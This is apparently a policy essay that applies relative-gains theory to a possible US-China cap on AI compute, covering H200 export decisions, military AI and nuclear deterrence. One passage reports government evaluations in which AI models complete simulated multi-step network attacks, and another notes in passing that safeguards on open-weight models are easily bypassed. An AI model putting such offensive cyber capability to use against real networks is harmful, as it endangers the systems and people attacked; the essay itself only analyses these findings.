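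In December 2025, after a meeting with Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* describes the charge as a 25 percent tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China. The January 2026 rules also require independent testing of the chips in the United States.

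A government with the same *k* could have made both decisions, so the reversal does not prove that *k* had fallen. If Chinese buyers pay an extra 0.5 to the US Treasury in the example, the American gain rises to 1.5 and the Chinese gain falls to 2.5. The government then approves the sale only if *k* is below 1.5. With a constant *k* of 1, it would ban the sale without the charge and approve it with the charge. The charge has this effect only if Chinese buyers pay it. If Nvidia absorbs it by accepting a lower margin, the money only moves from an American company to the American government.

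Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. A 25% share of that is $600 million, a small sum for a government that believes it is giving up part of a strategic lead.

Some supporters of the sales did not believe they were giving up an American advantage. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. On this view, the United States might gain more than China in the long run, so even a government with a very high *k* would approve the sales. Much of the dispute in Washington may therefore be about how much each country gains, with both camps giving similar weight to the difference in gains.

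Factors outside the formula could also explain the approval. Huang had lobbied for it for months, and it followed a summit at which the two presidents had other issues to settle. Grieco treats a state as a single rational actor, so a decision that a company won through persuasion is weak evidence of how the state weighs relative gains.

Washington's treatment of different chips is better evidence. Nvidia also asked to sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest family. Nvidia lobbied the same president for both products, so lobbying alone cannot explain why he approved only the H200. A government that cares about relative gains would draw this line, because better chips would help China catch up faster. The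 50 percent limit on H200 sales fits this pattern.

### Why China bought few H200s

China's response is harder to explain with the formula. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200s had arrived. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In November, about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them enter the mainland. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so the chips in Hong Kong equal roughly a third of the 1.8 million H100e that Zakaria counted inside China.

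Chinese companies wanted H200s. Sen, in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*, relays reports that a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) by late October, roughly three times the price a year earlier. If the sales helped China more than the United States, as American critics believe, China would accept them at any *k* under Grieco's formula. Relative gains could explain Beijing's refusal only if it thought the United States gained more, perhaps because Washington could later put pressure on China through buyers who depend on American chips.

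Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* attributes the restrictions to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology. Beijing could want this without comparing its gains with America's. If imported chips take customers from Huawei and delay a Chinese chip industry, Beijing may expect to be worse off in absolute terms, and *k* then plays no part in the decision.

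The details of the import licences favour this explanation. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that American licences let each approved company buy up to about 100,000 H200s, and that Beijing requires most of them to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia earns the same money wherever a Chinese company installs its chips, so if Beijing mainly wanted to deny the United States a gain, it would stop the purchases altogether. Keeping foreign chips out of the home market fits better with a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers.

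Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. The halt came a day after the Trump administration moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, but Nvidia gave no reason for it, so it is weak evidence about either government's *k*.

A cap would also require more than these export decisions did. Washington can tighten its licences, and Beijing can release the chips in Hong Kong whenever it likes. Under a narrowing cap, the United States would have to freeze its own stock of chips for years while China added to its stock, so the expected gap in gains would be much larger than from a limited sale of older chips. A government could therefore approve H200 sales and refuse the cap without any change in *k*.

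## The replies from institutionalists and bargaining theorists

Grieco held that *k* is above zero even between allies, because any partner may later turn hostile. His critics asked what a rival could do with its larger gain and whether doing it would be worthwhile. If the answers depend on circumstances, *k* does too, and a government that refuses one compute cap might accept another.

### Keohane's case for institutions

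In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane accepted much of the neorealist picture, including its premise that states are self-interested and have no authority above them, but he denied that this makes cooperation rare. He argued that states can build institutions that make cooperation safer. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) summarises how. Institutions spread information about what each state is doing, which makes violations easier to notice and gives states reputations to protect. Their rules define in advance what counts as a violation. Institutions also bring the same governments together repeatedly over many issues, so a state that cheats can lose later benefits, and governments can trade concessions across issues.

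Under a compute cap, a joint commission could keep a register of large data centres, decide whose quota a rented chip counts toward, and publish each side's total every quarter. A country that hid chips might then lose trade benefits as well as the cap.

Fearon's own model shows how quickly such a commission would have to work. Suppose a state receives *z* a year while both sides keep an agreement, *a* a year while it cheats unnoticed, and −*c* a year once the agreement has collapsed. It discounts future benefits at a rate *r*, and the other side needs Δ years to discover cheating and respond. Keeping the agreement is worth *z*/*r* in total, and cheating is worth (1/*r*)[*a*(1 − e^(−*r*Δ)) − *c*e^(−*r*Δ)]. The state therefore keeps the agreement as long as

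Δ ≤ (1/r) ln[(a + c)/(a − z)].

With invented values of *a* = 2, *c* = 0.5 and a discount rate of 10 percent, a state that gets half of a joint benefit of 1 will comply if the other side needs less than 5.1 years to catch it cheating. A state that gets only a fifth will comply if detection takes less than 3.3 years. The state that gains less from an unequal cap is more tempted to cheat, so faster inspection lets governments sustain more unequal caps.

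The calculation assumes that the cheated country can still retaliate. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's post, argues that this assumption fails whenever one side can eliminate the other, because there is then no next round in which to retaliate. Hidden chips would also prevent retaliation if they gave a country an overwhelming advantage.

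Inspection also does not address Grieco's worry about gains that both sides make without cheating. In his exchange with Grieco in the early 1990s, Keohane accepted that relative gains can block cooperation, but only if the partner could use its larger gain against the other state and had some reason to do so. He disputed the premise that today's friend may be tomorrow's enemy. Any two states could become hostile, but the United States does not plan its trade with Canada around the possibility of a Canadian attack.

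Keohane and Martin (1995), answering the realist John Mearsheimer, called the question of relative gains "muddled". They claimed that institutionalism subsumes realism because it specifies when realist propositions are valid. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* is scathing about this claim. Realists blame failed cooperation on anarchy, although anarchy is constant and cooperation varies. In the post's view, Keohane and Martin use institutions in much the same way, as a cause whose workings they do not explain.

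Keohane's conditions give little reason to expect the United States and China to agree to a narrowing cap. The two governments distrust each other, and compute has military uses. Duncan Snidal also found, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), that relative gains impede cooperation most when only two states are involved. A neorealist can therefore accept Keohane's argument and still predict a refusal.

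His argument is more useful for designing a cap than for predicting the response to one. China's 20 extra units would cause less alarm if China could not easily turn them to hostile use. The cap could confine them to commercial data centres, with inspectors who check what the chips are running. But operators can switch chips to other work within days, so the reassurance would last only as long as China kept admitting the inspectors.

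### Powell's model of a later attack

Realists and institutionalists had mostly traced their disagreement to what states want. Realists assumed that states care about relative gains, while institutionalists assumed that they care about absolute gains. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) rejected this explanation and traced the difference to the constraints that states face. Similarly, economists assume that a monopolist and a firm in a crowded market both want profit but behave differently because they face different levels of competition.

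States in Powell's model care only about their own absolute gains, but they still have reason to worry about an unequal agreement because the state that gains more can use its advantage in a later attack. A simplified version with invented numbers for a narrowing cap illustrates the logic.

Suppose the United States and China share influence and markets worth 40 units, of which the United States has 36 and China has 4. Before the cap, China has a 10 percent chance of winning a war in which the winner takes everything. It can expect 0.10 × 40 = 4 units from fighting, minus its losses from the war. It already has 4 units, so it does not attack.

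The cap then lets China's compute grow from 10 to 30 while America's stays at 100. Suppose this raises China's chance of winning to 25 percent, which is close to what Hirshleifer's ratio formula gives with *m* = 1. China can now expect 10 units from a war, minus a cost of *c*. It attacks if 10 − *c* is more than 4, so if *c* is below 6.

American officials foresee this before they sign. As in the earlier example, the added safety from the cap is worth 4 units to the United States. If China attacks, the United States can expect 30 units minus the cost of the war, instead of the 36 it has now.

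| | War costs each side 2 | War costs each side 8 |
|---|---|---|
| China's expected result if it attacks | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
| China's result if it does not | 4 | 4 |
| China's choice | Attack | Keep the peace |
| American result with the cap | 30 − 2 + 4 = 32 | 36 + 4 = 40 |
| American result without the cap | 36 | 36 |
| American choice | Refuse | Accept |

(The table omits China's own gain of 7 from the cap, which it would receive whether or not it attacked.)

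The same American government, with the same preferences, refuses the cap when war would do little damage and accepts it when war would do great damage. An observer who used Grieco's formula would think that the government's attitude to China had changed. In the first case, the cap leaves the United States 4 units worse off, so 4 − 3*k* = −4 and *k* is 2.67. In the second, the cap leaves it 4 units better off and *k* is zero.

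In this model, *k* is the harm a state expects from its rival's larger gain, divided by the difference between the two gains. When war does little damage, the harm is 8 units (6 in expected losses and 2 in damage from the fighting) and the difference in gains is 3, so *k* is 8/3. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* credits Powell's 1994 review of the debate with the general lesson that scholars had mistaken an effect for a cause. A state may well care about relative gains, but scholars need to explain how much it cares.

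### What changes if k is a result

Treating *k* as a fixed taste can give the wrong prediction about compensation. Suppose war costs 2 and China offers to buy American soybeans on terms that move 1 unit from China to the United States. The United States then gains 5 and China gains 6. With *k* fixed at 2.67, Grieco's formula gives *U* = 5 − 2.67 × 1, or 2.33, and the United States accepts. In the attack model the United States still refuses, because the soybeans do not reduce China's 25 percent chance of winning. The expected harm is therefore still 8, and the cap is worth 5 − 8 = −3.

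Unlike the soybeans, a smaller quota would prevent an attack. If China's stock could rise only to 15 units, it would have about a 13 percent chance of winning a war and could expect 5.2 units from it, or 3.2 after costs, so it would prefer to keep its 4 units. A government whose concern comes from the danger of attack should therefore want concessions on compute, or on whatever makes compute dangerous, and put little value on other concessions.

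Governments could also reduce *k* without changing the quotas, by making attacks more harmful to the attacker or less likely to succeed. Both countries have nuclear weapons, which already make open war enormously destructive for either side. It is uncertain whether advanced AI could reduce the harm to an attacker, for instance by letting one side disable the other's networks without provoking retaliation.

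Suppose American officials think fighting will cause losses of 2 with probability *q* and losses of 8 otherwise. The cap is then worth 4 − 8*q* to them, so they refuse it if *q* is above one half. The implied *k* is 8*q*/3, which is 0.27 if *q* is 10 percent and 2 if *q* is 75 percent.

This extension gives neorealists part of their answer to Powell. As long as an official can't rule out a war with few losses, *k* stays above zero, as Grieco maintained. Neorealists can also argue that *q* is a guess about technology that does not exist yet, and a state that guesses too low may not survive to correct its mistake. Grieco had already listed conditions that raise *k*, including how easily a state can turn a gain into power, so he and Powell disagree more about whether the concern can ever disappear than about which situations are dangerous.

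An essay in E-International Relations predicts that globalisation will move the world closer to Powell's case in which war is costly and cooperation is feasible. AI chips fit that trend poorly, because American export controls and Chinese import restrictions are separating the two countries' chip industries.

The simplified model also fixes China's chance of winning at 25 percent, whatever China does with its new chips. Later economists dropped this kind of assumption. In *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade*, Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022) model two countries that each divide their resources among consumption, future production and military strength. They ask when trade shifts the future balance of power enough to deter one country from trading. For a compute cap, the equivalent question is how many of its new chips China would devote to military work.

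### Evidence from Japan and from trade between enemies

Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) examined how the United States responded to Japanese industrial policy in fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television. Japan was an ally, but by the late 1980s many Americans feared that it would overtake the United States in advanced industries. American officials acted on this fear in aircraft and satellites but did much less in television, where the George H. W. Bush administration declined to back an American industry. Officials therefore worried about relative gains but did not reliably turn that concern into policy.

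Fearon doubts that Mastanduno's study measures relative-gains concerns. By Fearon's standard, leaders show such a concern only if they fear that the partner will use its advantage for military threats or economic extortion. Mastanduno wrote that the immediate concern was economic well-being, not military security. A government may want a high-technology industry whose costs fall as its output grows because the industry will make the country richer. That is a concern about absolute gains, even if officials express it by complaining about Japan. Fearon makes the same objection to Grieco's study of trade codes.

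The objection applies equally to chips. Two members of Congress may vote for the same export ban for different reasons. One fears that Huawei will take Nvidia's customers, which is a worry about American income, and the other fears what the Chinese military will do with Nvidia's chips, which is a worry about relative gains.

Peter Liberman's *Trading with the Enemy* (1996) looked at countries with more reason to fear their trading partners. Britain and Germany traded heavily until war began in 1914, and the United States was still selling Japan oil in 1941. If states refused every exchange that might strengthen a dangerous rival, this trade should have ended years earlier.

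But these cases do not show that *k* was near zero. A country has little reason to give up a sale if its rival can buy the same goods elsewhere, since refusing would cost it money without weakening the rival. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, so Washington's refusal to sell them does more damage today than a British refusal to sell coal would have done before 1914. The United States also cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, a few months before Pearl Harbor. Powell's model would predict this timing, because the expected harm from a rival's gain rises as an attack becomes more likely.

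### Bargaining that looks like fear

In his reply to Grieco, Fearon disputes the assumption that states are stuck with an unequal division. He argues that relative gains can block an agreement only if the states cannot promise not to exploit a future advantage and also cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves their present power. The United States and China clearly meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet with compute, because negotiators can divide it finely. If 30 units for China would upset the balance, they can agree on 20 or 12 instead.

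In 1991, Snidal had already made the point about dividing the benefits. Grieco replied in 1993 that states do sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it is implausible to expect them to routinely bargain the problem away. Fearon concedes that states which dislike risk might reject every division if they cannot tell how the gains will turn out. Compute gives some support to this exception, because negotiators can fix the number of chips exactly and still be unsure what those chips will be able to do in five years.

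Fearon suspects a bargaining problem when states fail to agree even though some division would suit them both. For example, the United States and China might both prefer any cap on China between 20 and 40 units of compute to an uncontrolled race, but Washington wants 20 and Beijing wants 40. Each may hold out, hoping the other gives way, while the race continues.

He models this as a war of attrition, in which the side that concedes first gets the worse deal. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the model's least efficient outcome, the chance of agreement within a year is 63 percent and the average wait is one year. The average wait is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so at 2 percent it would be five years, and the chance of agreement in the first year would fall to 18 percent.

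This result complicates Keohane's argument. Institutions that make a cap durable also make its terms matter more, because each country expects to live with them for longer. This gives both countries more reason to hold out for better terms.

The side with less to lose from a failure to agree can hold out longer. In a version of the model where neither side knows how much the other would lose, a government proves by waiting that it would lose little. A government that privately fears an AI disaster therefore has a reason to appear calm. American or Chinese officials who publicly dismiss the danger may mean it, or they may be trying to get a better quota.

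*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* takes the bargaining view further. Following the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, it treats every gain in a negotiation as relative, because a larger share for one side is a smaller share for the other, and it treats any later benefit as a dividend. By this account, the narrowing cap is a pure loss for the United States, whose share of the two countries' compute falls from 91 percent to 77 percent, and greater safety is the dividend. The post's own example shows why the dividend still has to count. In 1993, India accepted a border agreement with China that confirmed less than India wanted, and a theory based only on the division could not explain why it signed.

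### Telling the motives apart

A relative-gains concern can also resemble a fear of cheating, which makes a state doubt that its rival will keep to the agreed numbers, or wounded prestige, which makes it resent a visibly inferior rank even if its safety and income are unaffected. The difference should appear in how a government responds to a changed offer:

| Why a government refuses | What should change its answer | What should make little difference |
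|---|---|---|
| It fears what its rival will do with the extra compute | A smaller quota for the rival, or credible limits on hostile use | Stricter inspection of the same quotas |
| It expects its rival to cheat | Stricter inspection of the same quotas | A smaller quota that nobody can check |
| It is holding out for a better deal | A firm deadline, or compensation of any kind, such as soybean purchases | Evidence that the rival's compute has no military use |
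| It feels humiliated | The same stocks in a more respectful form | Secret compensation |

The prestige test requires the actual limits to stay the same. If Beijing rejected a treaty that fixed its stock at a tenth of the American one, the two governments could separately announce the same limits as national policies, with no ratio in the text. If Beijing accepted, that would suggest it had objected to the ratio more out of concern for prestige than out of fear. An equal ceiling would be a worse test because it would also allow China to expand its stock.

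A government's responses are better evidence of its motives than the reasons it gives. In the 1950s the Truman and Eisenhower administrations rejected arms control proposals because, they said, nobody could verify them. Verification was indeed difficult, since the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory. Nikita Khrushchev compared American inspectors to a mouse that cannot be kept from cheese. Yet Fearon cites Matthew Evangelista's finding that most American officials thought an arms build-up would serve the country better in any case. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military production indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return.

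Reconnaissance satellites solved much of the verification problem in the 1960s, and the superpowers then began serious talks on limiting missiles and missile defences. The main obstacles were which weapons to count and what relative levels to allow. American military officers still objected that the limits were hard to monitor, but Fearon thinks they often used this objection as an acceptable cover for disliking the terms. If inspectors learned to count AI chips reliably, Washington and Beijing might similarly move on to arguing about whether to include rented chips and what ratio is fair.

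The absence of talks on a compute cap is much weaker evidence. Governments that expect that an agreement can't be enforced have no reason to negotiate seriously over its terms, so disputes about shares may never come up. Washington and Beijing could be avoiding the subject because they fear unequal gains, because neither knows how to find hidden chips, or because one of them expects better terms later.

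## How military uses of AI raise the stakes of a compute gap

The simplified version of Powell's model assumed that 20 extra units of compute would raise China's chance of winning a war from 10 to 25 percent. But several other things have to happen before a country with more compute can defeat or intimidate a rival.

### From chips to leverage

Compute gives a country a military advantage only if the country turns it into better AI models or more copies of them, its armed forces adopt these systems, and the systems make a real difference in a conflict. If a rival government expects them to make that difference, it may give way in a dispute without a fight. A compute gap can therefore worry even a government that doesn't expect a war.

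A large lead in total chips can produce a smaller lead in AI models or in the number of copies an army can run. Barath Harithas argues in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, that China can match the best American models if one laboratory controls enough chips, whatever the national totals. He thought China could already equal the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. The number of copies an army can run also depends on its share of the national stock. If the United States had 100 units of compute and its forces used 5 percent, while China had 10 units and its forces used half, each military would have 5 units.

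Adoption is harder to measure. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that states need capable organisations to turn a general-purpose technology into military power. Electricity made warships faster and harder to detect, but only after navies had built it into them. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 articles from 2020 to 2022 in which Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics discussed the difficulty of developing and fielding AI, although the articles predate today's models.

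Slow adoption does not necessarily shorten a lead. Suppose the leader gets a new model *L* months before its rival, the leader's armed forces need *A* months to put it to use, and the rival's need *B* months. The leader then has a usable advantage for *L* + *B* − *A* months. With a seven-month lead and two years of preparation on each side, the advantage arrives late but still lasts seven months. If the rival needs only 17 months to prepare, the advantage disappears, and if it needs three years, the advantage lasts 19 months.

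The last two steps depend on how the armed forces use AI. Only the first row of this table is based on published test results, and the other rows are judgements.

| Military use | What matters most | How fast a rival could copy an edge |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Model quality, then the number of attempts | Months |
| Intelligence analysis | Quantity, once models are reliable | Months for models, years for satellites |
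| Autonomous weapons | The number of weapons | Months for a design, longer for factories |
| Command decisions | Model quality and speed | Months for models, longer for commanders' trust |
| Threats to nuclear forces | Near-perfect quality | Copying helps little; countermeasures could take years |

### Cyber operations

The best measurements come from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models on simulated computer networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, was the first to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

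A newer version of Mythos finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

More computation also helps. Models completed more steps when the testers let them process more text, up to the limit of 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. A state with plenty of chips can also make more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds 60 percent of the time has an 84 percent chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts, while a model that succeeds 30 percent of the time needs five attempts to reach 83 percent. More attempts can therefore make up for a weaker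 model, but only if that model sometimes succeeds, and real defenders might notice the first failure and block later attempts.

Rivals match this kind of edge quickly. About a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts. The institute later put the figure at 3. Chinese developers take longer. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap for open models had been six to ten months.

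A lead of a few months can still matter. Before Mythos, the institute estimated that the length of cyber task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead of its rival can handle tasks 1.8 times as long, and one seven months ahead can handle tasks 2.8 times as long. The leading country could use that time to repair its own networks or break into its rival's.

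The simulated networks in these tests were small and had no active defenders. The model started with access to them and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute says it cannot tell whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. Even a successful break-in might have little effect on a war if the other side could repair the damage in a day.

### Intelligence, weapons and command

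An army with more copies of a model can analyse more intelligence, such as satellite images and intercepted messages. A Reuters review of Chinese patents, tenders and research papers, published in the Taipei Times (2025), found that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and organisations linked to it were developing ways to analyse satellite and drone images quickly. A rival could copy the software within months, but it would still need satellites to collect the images. More analysis also does not guarantee better knowledge, because the same fake could fool every copy of a model. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, warns that Chinese agencies could use AI to create convincing false material for Western analysts.

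Armed forces may also need less compute than the national totals suggest. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that PLA experts propose using DeepSeek's models throughout the PLA's command and intelligence networks. They credit DeepSeek with making advanced reasoning possible on less advanced Chinese chips. If they are right, the PLA could adopt AI widely without closing the compute gap. But they are describing plans, and it is not yet clear how well the systems work.

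A compute cap would probably constrain autonomous weapons least. A drone carries a small processor, so large data centres matter mainly for designing it and training its software. The size of a drone fleet depends on factories. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) reports that Chinese military experts have drawn many lessons from the war in Ukraine for a possible conflict over Taiwan. It also describes Chinese reports that anti-drone technology is evolving rapidly, so an edge in one kind of drone might not last long.

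The US and Chinese militaries are still working out how to use AI-powered weapons. The PLA invited bids for AI-powered robot dogs in November 2024, but Reuters could not establish whether anyone had supplied them. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026.

For command decisions, one excellent plan is more useful than thousands of mediocre ones, so model quality matters more than quantity. Speed matters too. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) describes PLA thinkers who expected war to become too fast for people to follow, making human involvement a liability. But faster decisions leave governments less time to stop a crisis from escalating. A rival could obtain a similar model within months, but its generals would need longer to learn when to trust the model's advice.

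### Threats to nuclear forces

The most alarming use of AI would be against nuclear weapons. A country planning a first strike might hope to use AI to find hidden missiles and submarines, disable the networks that control them, or shoot down any missiles fired in retaliation. The attack would have to be almost perfect, because a few missiles that got through could destroy several cities.

Suppose a country has 200 nuclear launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker destroys all 200 with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. On average, two launchers survive. If the country doubles its force to 400, the chance of destroying them all falls below 2 percent.

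This calculation is weak because it assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. An attacker who found one flaw in the network that commands all the launchers might disable them together. The defender could build separate networks or more launchers, but that would take longer than the few months a rival needs to match a new AI model. If the defender lost its deterrent in the meantime, copying the attacker's AI would not restore it.

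### Could an advantage be decisive?

A *decisive capability* is AI capability great enough for one state to overpower or coerce the other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026) defines a related term, decisive strategic advantage, more strictly, as the ability to secure preferred outcomes in every area of power and to keep that position indefinitely. A state could coerce a rival in one crisis, for instance over Taiwan, without coming close to that kind of advantage.

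*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is one of the works that Patell and Guest cite for the claim that a state with sole possession of very powerful AI might upset nuclear deterrence and gain a decisive advantage. Such a state might design new kinds of weapon, carry out devastating cyberattacks or manipulate politics in other countries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage an attempt at dominance before it succeeds, and they favour keeping a balance of AI capabilities between states. President Trump put the idea more simply in November 2026: "whoever wins SI wins". (His administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI.)

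The opposing argument is that software is only one part of military power. Even a perfect AI-generated plan for a naval campaign can't be carried out without ships and missiles, and a military has to reorganise before it can use the plan. Patell and Guest also stress that an attacker has a decisive advantage only if it can reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a bearable level, which would take several difficult technical achievements at once.

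However, existing weapons and habits do not always protect a country. CSET (2021) gives the example of Blitzkrieg, in which the German army used motor vehicles and radios in a new way. The example supports the emphasis on organisation, since the vehicles and radios alone were not enough, but it also suggests that a large arsenal can quickly become less useful once an opponent reorganises.

The objections are strong for today's systems. No test of a model on an undefended network comes close to showing that a state could escape nuclear retaliation. The objections would be weaker if AI also sped up weapons design and production, or if a small lead in AI research grew into a large one. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long a lead would last and how much AI could change in the physical world during that time.

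A government may act before anyone settles this question. In one of Patell and Guest's models, China would lose *V* if the United States used a decisive advantage against it, and would lose *c* by starting a preventive war. If *p* is the chance that an American government that now intends restraint later turns aggressive, China holds back only if its expected loss from waiting, *pV*, is at most *c*. With invented values of *c* = 20 and *V* = 100, China holds back as long as *p* is at most 20 percent.

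In the model, the United States is assumed to get the advantage, but Chinese officials could also doubt that. Suppose they see a 30 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40 percent chance that it would then use it against China. The chance of the United States getting the advantage and using it against China is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6 percent, and China holds back. If American progress convinced them that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, that chance would be 40 percent and they would attack. A cap on American compute could prevent this by lowering the chance that the United States gets so far ahead.

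Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. The calculation still shows why an uncertain threat can matter. Chinese officials need only believe that the risk of a decisive capability is large compared with what they would lose by acting first, even if they think that capability is unlikely.

### Why a civilian model can alarm a rival

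In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, and when the second state responds, the first feels threatened too. AI makes this problem worse because outsiders struggle to tell civilian from military uses. Hickey observes that a customer service chatbot could be adapted to analyse intelligence, and that computers for climate modelling could run military simulations. The easier it is to switch between uses, the less a rival can learn from how a system is used today.

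In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. According to Kania, the Chinese military (PLA) held high-level seminars about the match, and its strategists concluded that AI could take a central role in command decisions. Go requires long and complicated planning, which probably made the comparison with war attractive, but commanders, unlike Go players, cannot see everything their opponent does.

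In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao analyzed more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and found that AlphaGo's release led to a significant increase in PLA publications on military AI. He used a statistical method that builds an artificial comparison group to estimate what would have happened without AlphaGo. Chinese military researchers also treated AlphaGo as a sign of American state power, although a company, DeepMind, had made it. The result is good evidence that a civilian success can change what a rival's military thinks about, although more articles do not necessarily mean more weapons.

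Americans view Chinese companies in much the same way. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI, claims that the Chinese Communist Party treats commercial AI systems as instruments of great-power competition. At least seven Chinese developers make capable models that anyone can download, and by this reasoning each new release looks like an act of the Chinese state.

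The same overlap makes it harder to agree on inspections of how a rival uses its chips. Hickey considers compute the most promising of the three main inputs, which also include data and algorithms, for telling civilian from military activity, but he still thinks the two are difficult to distinguish. Citing work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, he also notes that inspections are more likely to expose military weaknesses when a technology is used throughout both the economy and the armed forces. A government might therefore refuse inspections that would reassure its rival.

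### The November 2026 understanding

Limiting how armies use AI might seem an easier solution than limiting chips. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a limit of this kind. He said that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

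The two governments did not include their commitment to human control of military AI in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the commitment will work. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports a more general remark by Xi that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control.

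Even if both armies kept to the understanding, it would still allow most of the uses above. An officer could approve a strike after AI had found the target, planned the attack and guided the drones to it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. A country with more and better systems would keep nearly all of its advantage.

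The understanding could still make both countries safer by reducing the chance that a software error starts a war. If they gain about equally, then under Grieco's formula neither has a reason to refuse, whatever its *k*. The side whose AI can act faster might gain slightly less, since it gives up more by waiting for a human, but this difference is probably small compared with the difference in gains from a cap that shrinks a tenfold lead in compute to twofold.

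A stricter limit on use would not remove the worry about compute either. In Patell and Guest's model, an American promise of restraint does not lower *p*, because a government that means its promise may still turn aggressive later. China therefore still attacks if *p* is above *c*/*V*. The temptation to break a promise also grows with the advantage from breaking it. A government can drop a rule about human approval in an afternoon, while its rival might need years to build the data centres it had gone without, so each side has reason to keep watching the other's chips.

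Washington's behaviour fits this reasoning. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent defended these restrictions in the same interview and said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". On the race, he said, "We must stay ahead." This is only weak evidence about what a precise and inspected limit could achieve, because the chip rules came first and the understanding is vague.

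Bessent also gave a defensive reason for wanting a lead, claiming that AI-based cyberattacks come from Chinese models and that the best protection is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Many of those models are free to download, and The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that users can easily bypass their safeguards. Limits on military use would not bind criminals who download these models, so an official who sees the American lead as protection against cyberattacks would want to keep it even if China honoured every such limit.

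## Caps set below strategically decisive capability

The United States and China could agree not to build the most dangerous AI systems, which rules on military use would leave in place. If neither country may have AI strong enough to decide a conflict, each has less to fear from the other's share of the compute still allowed. Sensitivity to relative gains (*k*) then falls, and a government may accept unequal quotas that it would otherwise refuse.

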